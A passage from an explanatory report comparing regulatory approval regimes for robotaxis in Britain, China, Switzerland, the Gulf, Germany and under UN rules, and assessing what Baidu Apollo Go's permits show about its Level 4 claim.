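A British authorisation must specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, and the Act provides for a public register of authorisations. It also creates inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots earlier under separate permits. Trials in London with a safety driver on board do not require a vehicle to pass the self-driving test, so they are not evidence that Apollo Go's cars would pass it.

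### The UN regulation

The UN has two new sets of rules for automated driving systems because it has two international agreements on vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes China and the United States, whose members turn such texts into national rules. China led the work on No. 26, which the UN approved in June 2026, according to 北京青年报. UN regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so No. 185 should take effect around the start of 2027 if the UN adopted the two together.

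Both rely on a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. A robotaxi's safety case might start with the claim that the car reaches a safe place after any single failure. It would support that claim with a list of failures, the backup for each, and test results showing that the backup works. An assessor looks for anything missing from the list and for evidence that does not support the claim it is attached to.

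The authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety, tests the vehicle and receives reports of incidents once the vehicle is in service. A safety case suits Level 4 approval better than a fixed set of tests because no laboratory can test every failure on every road, whereas the manufacturer can at least account for all of them in a safety case. The weakness is that the manufacturer writes the safety case, so an assessor with less time and less knowledge of the system has to find what the engineers overlooked.

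Neither regulation specifies where a city must let robotaxis operate. Both are likely to change. In November 2026, a group including China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. China's industry ministry says that GB 44721 already covers the core requirements of No. 26. Sun added that GB 44721 is more detailed than No. 26 and better suited to Chinese traffic, with test scenarios that include electric bicycles.

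### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who assigns the level | Testing of fallback | Public information on the ODD | Who reviews incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cities | Manufacturer, using the national taxonomy | In some cities, including Shanghai | Usually the approved roads or area | City working groups and traffic police |
| China's GB 44721, from July 2027 | Manufacturer, subject to inspection | Required, with independent tests of the system | Manufacturer tells users the limits | National reporting system still in drafting |
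| Switzerland | Apparently the manufacturer | No results published | Service area | Unclear |
| Abu Dhabi and Dubai | Apparently the manufacturer | No results published | Some operating zones | Local authorities |
| Germany | Nobody; the law describes the function | Part of vehicle approval | Approved area | Federal Motor Transport Authority |
| Britain | Nobody; the law sets its own test | Part of showing that the car is safe | Places and circumstances in the authorisation | Statutory inspectors |
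| UN No. 185 | Nobody | Safety case and tests by the authority | None required | Approval authority, from manufacturers' reports |

No row shows a public body assigning an SAE level from its own examination of the car. The Chinese standard comes closest, because a system that cannot meet the Level 4 rules will not get approval as Level 4. Countries that leave levels out of their laws may still get better evidence on Baidu's claim, since they ask directly whether the car can stop safely without help. California showed the risk of relying on the level a company chooses when it let Tesla's choice keep Tesla customers' cars outside the testing rules.

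### Which approvals support Baidu's claim

Shanghai's permission to run without a safety operator is probably the best regulatory support for Baidu's Level 4 claim. Apollo Go was already fully driverless there in 2025, and the city's 2023 scheme required tests of failure detection and a minimal risk strategy before the operator could be removed. If Baidu's cars went through that scheme, officials or their laboratory have seen them respond to failures. But the results are not public, and Shanghai had no reason to test an RT6 on Wuhan's ring roads.

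Permits in other Chinese cities add less evidence, because some cities accept test results from elsewhere in the country. Jiangmen, for example, counts test plates and kilometres from anywhere in China when a company applies to run a paid pilot. Approval in thirty cities therefore doesn't mean that BaiduNn passed thirty separate examinations. Electrek praises Baidu's operating record in China and credits it with winning the Swiss permit. To the extent that this is true, the Swiss approval rests on the same Chinese evidence.

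The permits in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, without published test results, add little to what the empty driver's seat already shows.

The failure in Wuhan is the reason not to give any of these permits too much weight. The city had allowed paid driverless rides for more than three and a half years when the cars stopped in March 2026, and the national government responded by freezing new permits nationwide. Whatever checks Wuhan made did not prevent cars from stopping in the fast lanes of an expressway. Disconnecting a single test car could have shown whether losing its connection makes it stop there, but finding a fault that could stop a hundred cars on the same evening would have required an audit of Baidu's servers and its plans for a mass failure.
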